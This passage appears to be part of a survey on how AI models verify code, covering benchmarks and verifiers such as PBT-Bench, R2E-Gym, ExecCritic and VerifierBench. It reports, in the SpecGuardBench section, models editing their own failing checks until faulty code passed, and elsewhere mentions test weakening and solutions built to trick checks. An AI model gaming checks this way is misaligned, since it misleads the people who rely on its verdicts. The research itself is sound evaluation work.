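They also submitted a patch for an AWS CloudFormation tool whose hash function gave every list the same hash. The fifth report, about the date of Easter, turned out to describe intended behaviour.

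### Where current models stand

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 problems, with 365 bugs planted across 40 Python libraries. The researchers chose bugs that ordinary random inputs almost never trigger, so a model has to read the documentation and write a suitable generator. A bug counts as found if a test fails on the faulty library and passes once that bug is removed.

Models told to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation found between 42.1% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 83.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%, but only 39.3% when the prompt just asked for a failing test, because it usually stopped after one bug. A judge needs only one bug to reject a program, and Opus found at least one in 97% of problems even with the simpler prompt. That figure probably overstates how often a judge would catch a faulty program, since the problems contained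 3.65 bugs on average and the prompt implied that a bug existed.

PBT-Bench does not penalize tests that fail on correct code. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured these false alarms too. In each of 291 tasks, an agent received one requirement and an implementation, and wrote general checks along with inputs to run them on. The benchmark then ran the checks on a correct implementation, on a faulty one that the project's own tests had missed, and on valid alternatives that differed only in ways the requirement permits. No agent wrote checks that classified all of these implementations correctly in more than 63% of tasks.

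In that experiment, the agents saw a correct implementation, but a judge sees a candidate that may be wrong. Zhong and colleagues therefore repeated 100 tasks and showed the agents the faulty implementation instead. Each pair in the table gives the percentage of tasks first when the agent saw correct code, then when it saw faulty code.

| Model | Faulty code rejected | Valid code rejected | Every verdict right |
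|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 → 78 | 21 → 37 | 65 → 46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66 → 33 | 19 → 38 | 52 → 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70 → 67 | 23 → 48 | 52 → 28 |
| GLM-5.3 | 75 → 44 | 12 → 24 | 68 → 39 |

When their own checks failed on the faulty code, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always treated the checks as wrong and often changed them until the code passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always treated the code as wrong. This preserved their detection rates, but they also kept checks that were stricter than the requirement and so rejected correct code. Both habits skip the step of working out whether the code or the check caused each failure.

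### Telling a false property from a real bug

False properties are common even with recent models. Naziri and colleagues ran the Python agent's prompt with Claude Opus 5 and examined 30 distinct failures of its finished tests, of which only nine were real bugs. Careful screening makes a large difference. Before the researchers reported any bugs, another model discarded false alarms and they read every remaining case. By publication, maintainers had confirmed 109 of the 180 reported bugs, rejected three and not yet decided on the rest.

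A judge should start with the failing input. If the specification of the run-length encoder allows only letters, "33333a" is illegal. The judge can then narrow the generator, but it should exclude an input only if it can name the rule that makes the input illegal. In a sample of bugs that models missed when testing with Hypothesis, Jing and colleagues attributed 31% to filters that removed the inputs that trigger the bug.

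The property also needs a basis in the specification. The agent in the Python study tested whether Easter always falls on a Sunday. For the year 2480, one setting of the dateutil package returned 19 April, which Python treats as a Friday because it works out weekdays in the Gregorian calendar. But that setting gives the date in the Julian calendar, and the same day in the Gregorian calendar is 5 May, a Sunday. The agent also assumed that a class called `LookupDict` should behave like a Python dictionary, although its maintainer had already explained that it was not meant to.

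Running the property on known correct answers can expose other mistakes. For example, squaring the square root of a number should return the number, but in Python the result for 2 is 2.0000000000000004. An exact comparison would reject a correct function, so the property needs a small tolerance. If no correct answers are known, the judge can run the property on other programs written for the same task, as it would to check a doubtful test.

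A shrunk counterexample often shows whether the code is wrong, because it is small enough for the judge to work out the correct behaviour by hand. For the function that splits dictionaries, Hypothesis found a dictionary with two entries and a chunk size of one. The function returned the first entry twice and lost the second, which no reasonable reading of the task allows.

Sometimes a false property still reveals a real bug. The agent tested the property that the CloudFormation hash function always gives different lists different hashes. The function sorts a list's items before hashing them, so [1, 2] and [2, 1] are apparently meant to have the same hash, and the property would fail even after the proposed fix. But [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6] also had the same hash, which is a bug. A judge that discarded every failure of this property would miss that bug, so the judge has to assess the counterexample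 separately from the property.

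## Judging a change to a whole repository: R2E-Gym, Agentic Rubrics and ExecCritic

A contest program fits in one file. A coding agent fixing a bug in an existing project may change a few lines among thousands, and whether the change is right can depend on code elsewhere in the repository. The judge receives an issue (a bug report or request in ordinary language), the repository before the fix, and a candidate patch listing the lines to remove and add.

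Most of the experiments below use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. Each issue has a reference patch (the developers' own fix) and two groups of official tests that the agent cannot see. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass with the reference patch. The pass-to-pass tests pass with or without it, and check whether a candidate patch breaks something that used to work. A candidate patch resolves the issue if it passes both groups.

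### From checkout to verdict

One of these issues concerns Sphinx, a tool that generates documentation for Python code. A developer can describe a parameter by writing `:param dict(str, str) name: blah blah`, which gives its type and then its name. Sphinx should turn this into "name (dict(str, str)) - blah blah", but it printed "str) name (dict(str,) - blah blah". An execution-based judge evaluates a patch for this issue in seven steps.

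1. It checks out the repository at the commit before the fix. If the issue is an old one, it must stay away from the later history, which contains the reference patch.
2. It installs the project and the right versions of its dependencies in a sandbox, usually a Docker image, which packages software with everything it needs to run.
3. It runs the existing tests and records which ones pass. A test that already fails says nothing about the patch, and some tests may be flaky.
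4. It writes a test that reproduces the issue. Here the test passes the line above to Sphinx and compares the result with the correct text.
5. It runs this test on the original code, where the test should fail.
6. It applies the candidate patch and runs the test again.
7. It reruns the existing tests that passed in step 3, then decides.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, describe how their system handled this issue. The first candidate patch changed an unrelated parser, so the reproducing test still failed with the same garbled text. All 44 pass-to-pass tests passed, so a judge relying on existing tests would have accepted a patch that fixed nothing. The failure led the agent to the right file, where the code split the line at its first space, which fell in the middle of the type. The new code takes the last word as the name and everything before it as the type. This patch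 passed the reproducing test and all the official tests, but it still contained the useless change to the other parser.

The judge also has to distinguish a failed test from a failed run. In a Django issue about combining database conditions, the first patch made the program call itself until Python stopped it with a recursion error, which is a fault in the patch. With the reference patch, the same test passed, but a clean-up command then failed and returned an error code. A judge that used only the final exit code would have counted this as a failed test. ExecCritic's test runner therefore checks what caused an error and gives no verdict if, for example, a dependency is missing.

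### What it proves when a test fails and then passes

The results before and after the patch can combine in four ways.

| Original code | With the patch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | The patch produces the behaviour that the test requires |
| fails | fails | The patch is incomplete, or the test is wrong |
| passes | passes | The test does not reproduce the issue |
| passes | fails | The patch broke something, or the test requires the faulty behaviour |

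A reproducing test has to fail on the original code, because otherwise it would also pass with a patch that did nothing. But this failure only proves that the code and the test disagree. Suppose the test writer wrongly believes that Sphinx should shorten the type and expects "name (dict) - blah blah". The test fails on the original code, passes with a patch that contains the same mistake, and fails with a correct patch.

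A test can also require too little. For example, a test that only checks whether the output starts with "name" fails on the original code and passes with the correct patch, but also passes with a patch that drops the type.

Researchers can detect the first kind of mistake by running the test with the reference patch. Tao and colleagues define

Q(b) = B(b) · G(b),

where B(b) is 1 if test b fails on the original code, and G(b) is 1 if it passes with the reference patch. A test that expects "name (dict)" has Q = 0. The test that checks only the start of the output has Q = 1, because Q says nothing about the incorrect patches a test would accept. A judge working on a new issue has no reference patch, so it can measure only B.

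Many generated tests fail this check. *REAgent* (2026) applied a similar definition on three benchmarks and also required existing behaviour to stay intact. It found that 13% of tests were correct when a model simply wrote them. With its own method, which first works out the requirements and then improves the tests over several rounds, an average of between 23% and 46% were correct. Stronger models do much better. On SWE-bench Verified, Tao and colleagues measured 22.2% for an untrained Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters and 87.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

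### R2E-Gym's two verifiers

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared an execution-based and an execution-free judge on the same patches. Their 32-billion-parameter agent wrote 26 patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt resolved 34.4% of the issues, while always selecting a correct patch when there was one would have resolved 64.4%.

The execution-based verifier first runs the existing tests and keeps only the patches that pass the most. A testing agent, trained to explore the repository and learn from its existing tests, writes scripts of ten tests each. Each remaining patch scores one point for every generated test it passes.

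The execution-free verifier is a 14-billion-parameter model that reads the issue, the patch and the agent's trajectory, which is the full record of its reasoning, its commands and their output. It answers YES or NO to whether the patch is correct, and its score is

s = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

As the number of patches grew, the execution-based verifier levelled off at 43.7% of issues resolved and the execution-free one at 42.8%, for different reasons.

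The main problem with the tests was ties between patches. On most issues, fewer than a fifth of the tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many either passed on the original code or failed even with the reference patch, mostly because of errors in the test code. On a small share of issues, up to 10% of the tests were misleading, passing an incorrect patch and failing a correct one.

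The execution-free verifier gives finer scores, but the agent's own claims can mislead it. When Jain and colleagues trained it on patches without trajectories, its success rate fell from 42.8% to 37.6%, even though the patch alone determines whether the issue is resolved. Part of a trajectory is real evidence, such as the output of tests the agent ran. But in one failed attempt on SymPy, a mathematics library, the verifier judged the patch correct and gave the most attention to passages where the agent wrote that the fix worked and handled the edge cases.

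The hybrid verifier takes the n patches that the execution-free verifier ranks highest and adds the two scores for each. The execution-free score lies between 0 and 1, so it can break a tie but never outweigh an additional passed test. In this example, n is 2 and only patch A is correct.

| Patch | Execution-free score | Generated tests passed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 8 | 8.9 |
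| B | 0.6 | 8 | 8.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 9 | excluded |

C passes a misleading test that A fails, so the tests alone would select C. The combination excludes C and then ranks A above B.

With 26 patches, the hybrid resolved 51.0% of issues. More than half of its gain over the execution-free verifier came from the developers' existing tests, which raised the result to 47.4% without any generated tests. Adding tests from Agentless, an earlier system that wrote them without exploring the repository, raised it to 48.8%. Without the limit to the top n patches, the hybrid reached 49.8%.

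Extra tests were also a better use of compute than extra patches. With 16 patches per issue, the success rate was 47.6%. Adding five patches raised it to 48.4%, while running the testing agent five more times raised it to 49.3% and used less compute. These agents resolved far fewer issues than current ones, so the exact limits are out of date, but the problems of tied patches and of trusting the agent's own account do not depend on a particular model.

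### Written criteria in place of tests

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an agent that explores the repository and then writes a list of criteria, called a rubric. The agent gets up to 30 turns to search the code, read files and run commands. The four kinds of criteria cover whether the change is as small as the fix allows, whether it meets the requirements in the issue, whether it avoids cheating such as weakening tests, and whether the code should behave correctly when it runs. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 reads a candidate patch and decides whether it meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met.

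The judge never runs the candidate patch. But the agent that writes the criteria worked in a sandbox with the project installed, so the experiment doesn't show how good the criteria would be without that access.

The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved when each method chose among 16 patches. Only the perfect choice had access to the reference patch or the official tests.

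| Method | Runs the patch | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | no | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Patch most similar to the others | no | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| GPT-5 reads issue and patch | no | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Tests written by an agent | yes | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to an agent's own patch | no | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Agentic Rubrics | no | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | – | 51.4 | 65.6 |

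Agentic Rubrics beat every other method by at least 3.5 points. The generated tests are the closest comparison to the rubrics because the same Claude model wrote both after exploring the same repository. These tests did worse than GPT-5 reading the patch with no preparation. A generated test file has to run without errors of its own and separate correct patches from incorrect ones, and a missing file gave every patch a score of 0. Raghavendra and colleagues generated one test file per issue, whereas R2E-Gym combined several with the existing tests, so this result concerns a fairly weak form of execution-based judging. Combining the rubrics with the generated tests worked better than using either alone.

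To measure the value of exploring the repository, Agentic Rubrics also tests criteria that Claude wrote from the issue alone. The success rate fell by 4.0 points to about 36.6% for Qwen3-32B, and by 1.4 points to about 52.8% for Qwen3-Coder. So for Qwen3-32B's patches, the criteria were better than GPT-5's direct reading only when their writer had seen the code. In one SymPy issue, the criterion written from the issue alone required the patch to target the code that handles relational operators. After exploring the repository, the agent wrote that the patch should add a method called `visit_Compare` to a particular class, which GPT-5 can check much more reliably.

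The more specific criterion also rejects a correct patch that solves the problem elsewhere. Even the developers' own patches averaged only 0.82 under Claude's rubrics, mostly because the rubrics were too specific about where to make the change. Raghavendra and colleagues also looked at patches that passed the official tests but scored below 0.7. GPT-5 compared the failed criteria with the reference patch and tests. It classified 54% as useful, for example because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case, and 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise misguided. GPT-5 also graded the patches, so these labels are weaker evidence than a human review.

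Claude wrote a rubric for $0.25 per issue and a test file for $0.50. The rubric cost less because it took fewer turns to write. Grading 16 patches brought the totals to $0.29 with the rubric and $0.52 with the tests. These amounts don't include building the environments, which SWE-bench already provides.

### ExecCritic's separate test writer

Agentic Rubrics chooses among finished patches. ExecCritic uses a test to improve one patch, and it gives the two jobs to separate agents.

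1. The test agent receives the issue and the original code. It submits a test, the exact command that runs it, and a short statement of the behaviour it checks. The statement has to cite evidence from the issue, the documentation or existing tests, mention other readings the agent rejected, and list details that the test deliberately leaves open.
2. A control program runs the test on the original code. If the test passes there or doesn't run, the agent can try again, up to five submissions in total. The first valid test that fails is final.
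3. The repair agent, which never sees the test's code, writes a patch.
4. The control program runs the test on the patch. If the patch passes, the system submits it. If it fails, the repair agent sees the output and can revise the patch up to five times. It can also submit a patch that fails, if it thinks the test is wrong.

If no test qualifies in step 2, the system submits the first patch unchanged. The submitted patch counts as resolving the issue if it passes the official tests.

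Tao and colleagues trained both agents from the same Qwen3.5 model. The test agent first imitated 5,000 trajectories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then practised by reinforcement learning. A valid test earned a positive reward only if it failed on the original code and passed with the reference patch. The size of the reward depended on how well the test separated up to eight other patches that the official tests had already labelled. If TPR is the share of correct patches that pass the generated test and TNR the share of incorrect patches that fail it, the balanced accuracy is

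BA = ½(TPR + TNR).

The reward was 0.2 if balanced accuracy (BA) was below 0.8, 0.5 if it was at least 0.8 but below 1, and 1.0 if the test classified every patch correctly. Suppose all four correct patches and one of the four incorrect patches pass a test. Its BA is ½(1 + 0.75) = 0.875, so it earns 0.5. This discourages the test agent from writing lax tests, which a check against the reference patch alone cannot detect.

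The next table shows the share of tests that are valid (Q = 1) and the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that the repair agent resolves. The agent is either the untrained Qwen model or the version that Tao and colleagues trained to fix issues directly and to use test results.

| Source of the test | Valid tests | Resolved, untrained repair agent | Resolved, trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
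| No test | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official fail-to-pass tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests written by the untrained model made both repair agents worse. In this kind of loop, false rejections do more harm than false acceptances, because the system submits the first patch unchanged if it passes the test. A lax test can leave a wrong patch unrepaired, but it cannot lower the score by itself. The loss of almost four points must therefore come mainly from correct patches that failed a wrong test and that the repair agent then broke.

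Training the test agent turned the loss into a gain, and its tests were nearly as useful for repair as those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The complete system scored 11.4 points higher than the untrained repair agent without tests, but 7.1 of those points came from better first patches. Writing tests and revising patches also takes extra compute, which the version without tests could have used for more attempts.

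The test agent was trained only on Python. 66.7% of its tests for Rust were valid, compared with 58.3% for C++, 26.1% for C and 2.4% for Java.

Feedback from generated tests also helped a strong repair agent. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified when it used tests it had written separately. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it rose only from 61.6% to 62.3%, whereas feedback from the official tests would have brought it to 73.4%. Issues in SWE-bench Pro have 14 fail-to-pass tests on average, compared with three in SWE-bench Verified. ExecCritic's test covers one behaviour per issue, so it probably leaves more requirements unchecked on SWE-bench Pro.

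### Whether a patch and its test share mistakes

Tao and colleagues separated the two agents because an agent that misunderstands an issue can write a wrong patch and a test that confirms it. In one Django issue, a function had to raise an error if its argument `real_apps` had the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only under the condition `if real_apps:`, which skipped the check for an empty list because Python treats an empty list as false. The separately written test used an empty list and failed, and the repair agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None:`. If the same agent had written both the patch and the test, it might well have tested only a non-empty list, since it had overlooked the empty one.

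This is an illustration. ExecCritic's experiments don't compare tests written with the patch against tests written separately by the same model. The closest evidence is Zhong and colleagues' finding that agents wrote less accurate checks alongside faulty code. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) examines another weakness of tests that agents write while fixing an issue. Some of these tests print values for the agent to inspect, which checks the code only if the agent knows what the values should be.

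*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) reports that agents produced more tests that failed before the fix and passed after it when they wrote the test and a fix together. Finding the root cause gives the test writer concrete behaviour to check. To keep such tests from being lax, the paper's method, CoHarden, makes small changes to the current fix, most of which should introduce faults, and runs the new test and the previous one on each altered version. An altered version that passes the new test but fails the previous one suggests that the new test has become too lax, while one that fails only the new test suggests that it has become stricter.

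These comparisons can make a test stricter, but they cannot show that it checks for the correct behavior. If the agent wrongly expects "name (dict)" in the Sphinx issue, the fix, the altered versions and both tests will all be based on that mistake. Separate agents are more likely to notice it, though Tao and colleagues point out that theirs can still misread an issue in the same way. The programs and tests in CodeT's pass matrix can also reflect a shared misreading.

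### The case against building environments

All of these tests need a project that installs and runs. For each repository, someone has to find compatible versions of its dependencies, build an image, identify the relevant tests and write scripts that run them and read the results. Jain and colleagues collected build scripts for R2E-Gym partly by hand, and the 4,578 tasks they used for training come from just ten repositories. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that even advanced automated pipelines can set up only a limited share of repositories. Many private and older projects have no reproducible environment or adequate tests.

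Coding agents can work without an environment, though they resolve fewer issues. Zeng and colleagues ran four models on three benchmarks in a bare Linux system that contained the repository but none of its dependencies. The share of issues resolved fell by 7.1 points on average, and by only 3 to 4 points for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four. However, such a system lacks a way to tell which patches are correct.

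Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-RM* that tests from real repositories are often too specific or even unrelated to the issue, and that a pass-or-fail reward is too coarse, which is also the argument for CodeScaler. Their reward model reads an agent's whole trajectory instead of running tests, and gives a score between 0 and 1, as R2E-Gym's execution-free verifier does. Using it to choose among 32 attempts per issue raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%.

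Shum and colleagues also found that how well a reward model selects attempts is a poor guide to its usefulness in training. Two early versions improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but reinforcement learning progressed smoothly with the first and became unstable and collapsed with the second. Selection depends only on which attempt ranks first, whereas training uses the scores of all attempts. The first version had an AUC of 0.764 for ranking correct attempts above incorrect ones, and the second 0.669.

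The second version's scores were also less reliable as probabilities. Researchers measure this by sorting attempts into groups with similar scores and computing the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_g / n) · |share correct in group g − average score in group g|,

where n_g is the number of attempts in group g and n the total. If attempts that score 0.9 are correct only 60% of the time, that group contributes an error of 0.3 in proportion to its size. The error was 0.077 for the first version and 0.210 for the second.

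Good calibration required a lot of data. Calibration error fell from 0.481 after training on 500 trajectories to 0.067 after 100,000. With fewer than 5,000, the model's choices could get worse as the number of attempts grew, because a single incorrect attempt with a very high score can be chosen over correct ones. Shum and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with the final model gave a resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified 3 points higher than learning from execution alone.

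Like CodeScaler, SWE-RM runs no tests when it scores an attempt, but it was trained on labels that came from tests. It also depends on execution because the trajectories it takes as input can include the output of code that the agent ran. That output would contain much less evidence if the project's dependencies were not installed.

Dockerless is an agent that scores patches by exploring the repository with search commands. It receives the issue, the candidate patch and the reference patch, and asks two to four questions, such as where the fix must take effect and what else it could break. A separate agent searches the code for the answer to each question. The model then gives a verdict and converts it into a score. In one case, a patch for the plotting library Matplotlib solved the issue with different code from the developers'. An earlier reward model, the DeepSWE Verifier, scored this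 correct patch 0.035. Dockerless confirmed that the change applied to both axes and scored it 0.996.

On 500 trajectories from SWE-bench Verified, Dockerless had an AUC of 81.0%, compared with 75.9% for GPT-5.4 as a judge and 66.7% for the DeepSWE Verifier. Without the questions it uses to explore the repository, Dockerless still reached 78.3%, so most of its lead over the DeepSWE Verifier comes from its training, its base model or the reference patch. Agentic Rubrics reached 88.6% without a reference patch, but on different patches, so the two figures don't show which judge is better.

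Dockerless worked almost as well as running the official tests when used as a training reward. The table shows the percentage of issues resolved by a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| DeepSWE Verifier | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| Dockerless | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
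| Official tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

The gains are small even with official tests, so the experiment leaves little room for rewards to differ. The weaker DeepSWE Verifier brought no improvement on any of the three benchmarks. Dockerless helps by removing the need to build an environment for each repository, not by shortening test runs. An agent took 2,308 seconds on average to produce a patch, while scoring it took 41 to 180 seconds, depending on the reward. Dockerless was the slowest of the model-based rewards.

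The judges in this section had different information to work with, and Dockerless is the only one that sees the reference patch.

| Judge | Basis for the score | Runs the patch | Sees the reference patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym, execution-based | existing and generated tests | yes | no |
| R2E-Gym, execution-free | patch and trajectory | no | no |
| Agentic Rubrics | written criteria | no | no |
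| ExecCritic | one generated test | yes | no, but its training rewards use it |
| SWE-RM | trajectory | no | no |
| Dockerless | answers about the repository | no | yes |

Dockerless uses a reference patch, which exists for issues that developers have already fixed but not for open ones. This makes it suitable for training on a project's history. To judge a new patch for an open issue, a user can have a model read the patch or write criteria for it. If the project can be installed, the developers' existing tests are the easiest addition, and they accounted for more than half of the hybrid's gain in R2E-Gym.

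## Checks that reject valid work or change their verdict: VerifierBench

In the ExecCritic experiments, an untrained model's tests made patches worse, mainly because the tests failed correct patches. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this problem is across 19 models. Each model received a task and wrote a check, a program that takes a finished solution and returns pass or fail. The model never saw the solutions its check would later judge.

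### How the benchmark works

VerifierBench has 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. In 95 of them, a solution is a set of function calls, such as cancelling five bookings with the right arguments. In another 80, an agent acts in a simulated environment, such as a shop's order system, and the check can inspect what the agent did or changed. The other 47 are issues from SWE-bench Verified, where the solution is a patch.

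The model gets the same instructions and environment as an agent solving the task, and has 90 minutes to write the check. It can also try the check on solutions it writes itself, which Yin and colleagues call self-tests. They then run the finished check on hidden solutions with known labels, 4,993 in total. The 1,566 valid solutions include each task's reference solution, versions of it that differ only in presentation, and solutions that reach the goal in another way. The 3,427 invalid ones are unfinished or slightly wrong, break something else, or try to trick the check.

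If A is the percentage of valid solutions that a model's checks accept and R the percentage of invalid ones they reject, both averaged over tasks, the model's score is

score = A + R − 100.

A check that accepts three of four valid patches and rejects nine of ten invalid ones scores 75 + 90 − 100 = 65 on its task. A check that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. A check that crashes or times out on a patch gets no credit for that patch, so scores can fall below 0.

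All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. They accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.1, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 54.0. For every model, the checks gave an explicit "fail" to most of the valid solutions they did not accept, so crashes and timeouts explain only a minority of these errors.

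### The code tasks

The next table shows eight of the models on the 47 code tasks, with their scores on all 222 tasks for comparison.

| Model | Valid patches accepted | Invalid patches rejected | Score, code tasks | Score, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 79.5% | 97.5% | 76.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.3% | 97.5% | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 93.2% | 66.8 | 44.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4% | 95.6% | 59.0 | 54.0 |
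| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.5% | 95.6% | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 40.0% | 81.4% | 21.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 93.6% | −6.4 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.3% | 69.9% | −25.9 | 14.2 |

The best models do better on code than on the benchmark as a whole, but even Kimi K3 accepted only four in five valid patches. The 19 models averaged 40.2% on code, 79.2% on function calls, and 27.7% on tasks in a simulated environment. Function calls are probably easiest because there are fewer valid ways to write them.

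On the code tasks, 17 of the 19 models accepted none of the solutions designed to trick the check, and the other two accepted 2.1%. Across all tasks, the acceptance rates for such solutions ranged from 0.8% to 13.6%. A low rate is weak evidence of a good check, because GPT-5.1 accepted none of these solutions on the code tasks but also rejected every valid patch.

The results also depend on the harness, the software through which a model runs commands and edits files. The scores above all come from Pi, a small open-source harness. Switching from Pi to Anthropic's Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 54.0 to 66.2, while switching to OpenAI's Codex lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 52.9 to 26.2. Some of the checks that GPT-5.5 wrote in Codex required a patch to contain particular text or change a particular place in the code, and rejected valid fixes without running them.

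### Checks that reject everything

Yin and colleagues examined nine models' results task by task. For each model, 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections came from checks that rejected every solution to their task, valid or invalid.

In a separate run with GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code, 131 of the 222 checks accepted every valid solution, 22 accepted some, and 69 accepted none, which made those 69 useless for their tasks. The overall acceptance rate was 67%, but a valid solution's chance of passing depended mostly on which check was used.

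The harm depends on how the verdict is used. In best-of-N selection, every candidate gets the same verdict, so the choice is no better than random. In training with an all-or-nothing reward, every program gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. In a repair loop, the agent may keep changing a correct patch until it breaks.

A check is faulty if it fails a solution known to be valid, but a judge working on a new task may not have such a solution. It can still suspect a check that fails every candidate, because each additional independent program that fails makes it more likely that the check is faulty.

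"Every solution" here means every hidden solution, and each code task has only about four valid patches among them. Those patches can be very similar, so a check may reject all of them and still accept a valid patch that takes a different approach.

### Two checks that banned the right files

A bug in Django, a web framework, made some database queries refer to the wrong model when they combined `OuterRef` with a negation. GPT-6 Astra wrote a check that rejected any patch to a file named `conftest.py`, `sitecustomize.py` or `__init__.py`, presumably to stop patches from interfering with the tests. But Django keeps ordinary source code in `django/db/models/fields/__init__.py`, and all four valid patches change that file, so the check rejected them without running any code.

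The model had otherwise tested its check thoroughly. It fixed problems with running commands, formatting patches and resetting the environment until its own correct patch passed and both an incorrect patch and an empty one failed. But its correct patch changed a different file, `query.py`, so the model never tested the ban on `__init__.py`.

In Claude Code, the same model wrote a check that protected the test files, allowed changes to the rest of Django, and ran a test of the `OuterRef` behaviour along with existing tests. It accepted all four valid patches and rejected all ten invalid ones, which the stricter check had also rejected. The model's own correct patches again changed only `query.py`, so the second check was better because of its rules, not because the model had tested it on more kinds of patch.

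Both checks that GPT-6 Astra wrote in Claude Code for an issue in Matplotlib rejected all four valid patches, because neither allowed changes to the code for three-dimensional plots in `lib/mpl_toolkits`. One check had a list of directories that a patch could change, and the other had a rule about protected files. The passing self-tests changed files elsewhere, such as `ticker.py`.

More self-tests of this kind would not have helped, because the check already allowed every solution the model tried. Tests with invalid patches would not have helped either, because the check is right to reject a wrong patch that changes a banned file, even if the ban is a mistake.

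### Checks that never accepted anything

Yin and colleagues traced 16 of GPT-6 Astra's faulty checks to conditions that the task did not require. In eight of them, including those for Django and Matplotlib, the model had tried only solutions that met the condition. In the other eight, no valid solution passed during testing.

Those eight are all customer-service tasks in a simulated bank or shop. In one, an agent had to submit a credit-card application and record why the customer was closing an account. The check's list of permitted tools left out a harmless one that looks up the customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that tool, so the check rejected them all. The model had tried a solution it judged correct, but the test failed because the model had already used its 20 allowed runs of the environment. It submitted the check anyway and noted that the testing was incomplete.

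Extra reasoning can make this more likely. In the Pi harness, GPT-6 Astra used up its 20 runs on 4 of the 127 code and simulated-environment tasks at low effort and on 77 at high effort. Its overall score rose by only half a point.

Yin and colleagues chose the 16 checks to explain failures, so the numbers don't show how common each mistake is. They recommend linking every condition to a stated requirement, then testing it with a valid solution that differs in a way the task permits, such as a patch to another file. They also recommend that the model leave enough runs to test the final version. They did not measure how much these steps help.

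### Veritas

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tried to improve the checks by changing the harness. The team includes three of VerifierBench's developers. Veritas adds three things to OpenCode, an open-source coding agent:

- A list of what the check will receive when it runs, for example the patched repository but not the agent's conversation. If nothing on the list can show whether the solution meets a requirement, the model must declare that requirement unchecked.
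- A library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance and airline service. The model uses it only when the check will receive a record of what the agent said and did, so it plays no part in judging patches.
- Nine principles for writing checks. For example, the check should test results and not details that the task leaves open, and each comparison should be as loose as it can be while still separating correct solutions from wrong ones.

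After the model writes a check, the system tries it out. If the check crashes or accepts a solution known to be wrong, such as an unchanged repository, the model gets one chance to rewrite it. The other harnesses in the comparison also had this step.

Zhang and colleagues measure agreement with the official tests by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of solutions on which the two verdicts agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If one solution in three is correct, a check that rejects everything agrees with the official tests 67% of the time. Chance agreement is also 67%, so κ is 0. Their version, κ*, counts a missing verdict as wrong.

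With GLM-5.2 as the model in every harness, Veritas scored 0.720 on 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and seven other harnesses scored between 0.396 and 0.693. Its lead of 0.027 over the best of them is small, since a second run of Veritas scored 0.741, a difference of 0.021 from the first. Zhang and colleagues had also used SWE-bench tasks while designing the system. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, is a fairer test because they added it later. Veritas scored 0.465 on it, and the next best harness scored 0.387. The advantage also depends on the model, since Codex did better than Veritas on both benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Sol.

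Removing the list of inputs lowered κ* on SWE-bench Verified from 0.741 to 0.579, mostly because the number of solutions without a verdict rose from 15 to 46. Removing the principles lowered κ* by only 0.032. For code, then, Veritas helped mainly by getting more checks to run.

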